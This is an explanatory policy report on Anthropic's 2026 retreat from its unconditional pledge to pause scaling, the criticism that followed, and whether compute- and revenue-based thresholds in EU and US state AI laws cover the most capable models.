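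Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. The company would have to stop training more powerful models "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with them, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, credits frameworks of this kind with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. That is some evidence that a company near the frontier can influence the rest of the industry.

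On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. It described a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

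Whether that argument holds depends on how many rivals there are. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider promises, but one can add a promise to their model. If two fully hostile teams compete and one is 0.25 ahead, the leader's safety without a promise is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. If the leader binds itself to full precautions, the rival wins with a safety level of almost 0.75, so the risk falls to about 25%. But if a third team is just 0.05 behind the second, those two race each other after the leader's promise, the winner's safety is only 0.05, and the risk rises to 95%. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore weak when there are only two teams but sound in a crowded field, and Anthropic describes the field as crowded.

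The new policy keeps two commitments to delay, both of which depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model as described above, for as long as the lead lasts.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Neither commitment applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and even one such competitor can't make a strong case for its model's safety. The first condition holds now, because OpenAI's best model has been about level with Anthropic's since mid-November and Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else was close. One competitor without a strong safety case would therefore be enough to release Anthropic from both commitments. These terms come from version 3.0, and Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May.

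Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. It can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. If that argument plays a major part, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

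Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments with the change, and that some now regarded any developer's safety promises as worthless. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbot could already do.

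Financial pressure also makes a pause harder. Anthropic's compute cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $6.6 billion for two months, and the company can't cancel most of its large contracts. During a pause, it could still use those chips to serve customers or study safety. But the investors and lenders whose capital keeps a careful developer at the frontier expect growth, and each new commitment makes stopping more expensive.

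### Warnings, a slowdown plan and a protest

Anthropic's public warnings grew stronger after it dropped the promise. On 4 June 2026 it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development (quoted in Scientific American). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that within the same two weeks both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models and confidentially filed to go public.

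In September, Amodei went from defending the option to calling for its use. He wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer and work on the risks needed time to keep up. Leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which Atlantic Council experts assess in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). These commitments are probably the best evidence for the second plan, because a company with weak models would have had little to offer in such a deal. About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch's index. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, so the release doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its own advice, and outsiders have little way to check whether it did.

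On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short declaration called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

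The signatories include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up, so they can't all want Anthropic to slow down. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". Some also have competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

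Anthropic's own documents largely support the first accusation. The company did weaken its pledges, but it did so openly, announcing the new policy and explaining its reasons on its website the day the policy took effect (Anthropic, 2026). The declaration doesn't name any law that Anthropic lobbied on, so readers can't judge the lobbying charge from it.

In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". Nobody disputes its commercial success any longer. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety as an Anthropic researcher in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale.

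Both sides' arguments depend on what rivals would have done if Anthropic had stayed small or stopped, which nobody can observe. If rivals would have moved just as fast, Anthropic's presence at the frontier does little harm and may do some good. If Anthropic's money and models pushed them to go faster, the second plan has helped create the race that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise.

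### What each plan needs from the ranking

| Plan | What it needs | If the leader changes often |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses alone | A long lead that it can measure | Fails |
| A careful developer influences the others | A place in the leading group | Still works |
| Allies stay ahead through chip controls | Every leading developer inside the alliance, and common rules for them | Still works |
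| All developers near the frontier slow down together | Wide membership and a way to check | Unaffected |
| Society prepares for wide access to powerful models | Time before followers catch up | Unaffected |

The second plan fits the record of 2023 to 2026 better than the first, because capital has kept developers in the leading group much more reliably than in first place. But the second plan fails if influence requires being ahead at one critical moment.

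Chip controls don't depend on which American company leads. But the alliance can use its lead for safety only if its own companies slow down together. Otherwise, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep racing each other no matter how far behind China was. Even doubling the compute gap with China would add only two or three months to the lead.

Based on scores from August 2026, Anthropic could have paused alone for about three weeks before OpenAI caught up. If OpenAI had paused too, the next developer was Moonshot, in China, which was about four and a half months behind Anthropic at the frontier's usual rate of progress. Adding Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to the pause would have gained no more time, because all three scored below Moonshot. Adding Moonshot as well would have gained only about three more weeks, because Alibaba was just behind it. A pause by the two leaders would therefore have gained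 most of the time available from any agreement that didn't include nearly every developer.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that American restraint would hand the lead to China. That is a good objection to a long pause by American companies alone, but a weaker one to a pause of a month or two. Public scores probably understate how far behind Chinese developers are, which would leave slightly more room for a pause.

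A wider agreement would need someone to check that members kept to it. Anthropic itself suggests that outside bodies should judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers and that countries should align their standards. Such a system would work the same way whichever company was leading.

Preparing society doesn't require any developer to stop. As a small example, Anthropic's policy includes plans to identify the most worrying ways AI could help make biological weapons, and to give policymakers proposals for detecting and responding to an attack early. Software companies can similarly use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before attackers have models as good. That work has to be done before a follower publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download, which has recently happened between two and ten months after the frontier reached that level, depending on the skill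 and the test.

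## Do rules aimed at the largest developers reach the most capable models?

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois now put special safety duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. They mainly aim to prevent large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. All four laws use size as a stand-in for capability, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and, in the state laws, also by the developer's revenue. These tests pick out the right models only if the largest developers have the most capable ones.

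### Why lawmakers measure size

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve chips in advance and can multiply their number by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the run. The developer can't know the model's capabilities until it has done at least some of the training. Under the AI Act, a developer that expects to cross the compute threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, even if training is still under way.

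A size test also spares small firms. In the law, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

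California officials must review the law's definitions every year and consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result. Training compute is a simple test that developers can apply early, but it is hard for outsiders to check. In August 2026, Epoch AI had no compute estimate for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro, the two highest-scoring models, so outsiders could only guess whether either passed the thresholds, and by how much.

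### The four tests

The AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train has such capabilities.

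The state laws have two tiers. The first covers any developer of a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These developers must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The second tier covers "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. They must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

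The table draws on the legal texts, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
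| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 2028 for risk plans and yearly outside audits |
| Can a regulator add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

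Models on sale in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that a developer covered by one state's law will almost certainly be covered by the others.

Revenue is a poor measure of a developer's resources. Anthropic took first place on Epoch's index twice in 2024 and spent $2.4 billion on compute that year, but its revenue was about $400 million. If California's law had applied in 2025, that revenue would have been too low for Anthropic to count as a large frontier developer. Amazon and Google had invested billions in it, but their revenue would not have counted because an investor is an affiliate only if it controls the company. New York and Illinois also reserve their fines for large frontier developers, so a smaller developer has duties but faces no fine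 for ignoring them.

### Running models through the tests

The scores below are from Epoch AI's data of 12 August 2026. Epoch labels each compute estimate with its level of confidence, and "speculative" means lower confidence than "likely".

| Model | Released | Training operations | Confidence | Score | EU line | State line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 | Above | Below |
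| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 150 | Just below | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 | Below | Below |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 | Above | Above |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144 | Above | Below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 | Above | Below |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have the same score, but GPT-5 is above the EU threshold and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also above that threshold, although it scored eight points lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Grok 4 is the only one of the six models above the state threshold, and three of the others scored higher.

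Some of these results could easily change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cross the EU threshold with 3% more compute, and the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. GPT-5 would cross the state threshold if Epoch's estimate were a third too low, and Grok 4 would drop below it if the estimate were more than five times too high. The top four scores are too close to rank. But no plausible error would make training compute a good guide to score here, because Grok 4 used far more training compute than Kimi K2.5 and scored roughly the same.

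The models also came out at different times. GPT-5 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out a day after GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 12 points higher. If the EU test should cover only models that are at the frontier on release, it made sense for it to include GPT-5 and arguably to leave out DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The mismatch matters more if a given level of capability remains dangerous after newer models surpass it.

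### Later training and borrowed models

All four laws count training that a developer does after the first large run, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting one model's training into stages. The state laws include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes in the total. The Commission also counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including data it throws away, but not the compute for research experiments.

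Training on a stronger model's outputs is a bigger gap. The Commission counts only the compute used to generate the outputs, which is very little, and not the compute used to develop the stronger model. A developer might collect 100 billion tokens of answers, about the amount in the MiniMax exchanges that Anthropic complained of. Generating them would take about 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the EU threshold, even if the stronger model used a trillion parameters for every token.

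The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. It applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with the revenue test. The amended text has no clause on distilled models. The spending test might not have covered DeepSeek anyway. At the price per operation DeepSeek gave for V3, a run the size of V4-Pro's would cost about $16 million, so DeepSeek would need seven such runs to pass $100 million.

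A company can also improve a model that somebody else trained. In the EU, it takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. DeepSeek's reasoning training improved V3 a lot but added only about a fifth to its training compute, so another company doing the same work on V3 would have stayed below the limit. The California and New York laws seem to leave out such a company too, because they define a frontier developer as one that has itself used enough computing power to pass their thresholds.

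### The threshold as a first filter

Compute thresholds can be defended even if they don't rank models correctly, because a threshold can work as an easy-to-apply first filter that regulators then correct. The AI Act allows corrections in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it has to prove this and can't rely on its own safety measures. Anthropic could plausibly make that case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet today.

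The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria begin with measures of size, namely the number of parameters, the training data and the compute (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*). But a model qualifies if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a small model can qualify too. This power is only useful if the Commission notices such a model quickly and acts on it. State regulators don't have this power, and the states would have to amend their laws to reach a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

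The best defence of rules aimed at the largest developers is that these developers usually reach new dangerous capabilities first. In building cyberattacks, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came about five months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Requiring the first developer to test its model and report the results can give everyone else some warning. Size also matters directly for one risk, because a developer needs a great deal of compute to run large numbers of AI agents on its own research. The reports on internal use required by the state laws address that risk, which is smaller for a developer with a tenth of the compute.

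### The follower with fewer duties

Critics answer that a warning doesn't restrain the next developer to reach the same capabilities. Followers have recently taken two to ten months to match the frontier, because they can copy methods and train on stronger models' outputs. Epoch estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train. GLM-5.3 would have needed about 23 times as many operations as GLM-4.7 to reach the threshold in the three state laws, so it is very probably outside them.

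In the EU, such a follower can also be exempt from some of the ordinary rules, including the requirement to keep technical documentation for regulators, if its model is below the threshold and has a free and open licence. The exemption ends if the model counts as a systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model that nearly matches the frontier therefore has the lightest duties of all, even though nobody can withdraw the model once people have downloaded it.

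This doesn't mean the rules give followers a large commercial advantage. The maximum fine for a first violation in the three states equals about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's fines are larger, since 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. But the duties mostly involve testing and paperwork that the leading developers already do to some extent under their voluntary policies. The criticism is much stronger on safety than on fairness.

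Lowering the threshold would solve only part of the problem. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but regulators may find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese developer that has no European office and gives its model away.

### Capability tests, spending thresholds and moving lines

Regulators could test models' abilities directly. They would then probably treat GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the same, however their developers trained them. Choosing the tests would be hard because the choice of benchmarks can change a model's apparent lag by months. Tests for specific dangers would work better than one overall score, since a model can be strong at office work but weak at hacking, as Kimi K3 was. A threshold of 150 on Epoch's index would also be very imprecise, because the 90% interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs from about 147 to 157, a range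 equal to nearly nine months of progress.

The AI Act already has a capability test in principle, but its standard is relative. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as models improve. A model with GPT-5's abilities would have met the definition in August 2025 but might not meet it now, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

A threshold on a company's total research spending would be harder to avoid through clever training. It would include experiments, which cost far more than final runs, and it would cover a company that trains on the outputs of other companies' models or improves someone else's model. A threshold of $100 million a year in research compute would cover Z.ai and MiniMax, which each spent more than that in part of 2025 alone, though each had revenue of less than $60 million in the same months. A $1 billion threshold would probably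 have excluded both.

The main drawback of a spending test is that regulators would need each company's accounts. DeepSeek doesn't publish any, and Google would have to separate its spending on frontier model research from its spending on search and advertising research. The test would also cover developers that spend heavily on weak models, as Amazon did for two years.

Lawmakers could also keep the compute test and change the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. More efficient hardware makes large training runs common, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms let smaller runs produce dangerous models, which is a reason to lower it.

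A compute threshold that tracks the largest training runs quickly diverges from one that tracks a fixed level of capability. A threshold set at 10^26 operations in late 2023 would have to rise to about 1.25 × 10^28 after three years to keep up with the largest runs, which have grown about fivefold a year. That is 25 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. To stay at the same capability, it would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24, based on the older estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 would both be above that level. On the newer and very uncertain tenfold estimate, it would fall to 10^23, which the Commission already uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

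California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that the law keeps applying to frontier models and "well-resourced" developers. Updating the law this way makes sense for dangers that only the newest models pose, such as AI that speeds up its own development. It makes less sense for help with biological weapons, because abilities that are no longer new stay dangerous as they get cheaper.

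Lawmakers could set two thresholds, with full duties above the higher one and only a few tests for specific dangers above the lower one. The lower threshold need not cost small developers much if governments run the tests themselves. American and British government testers have already assessed Chinese models, but only after the developers had released them.
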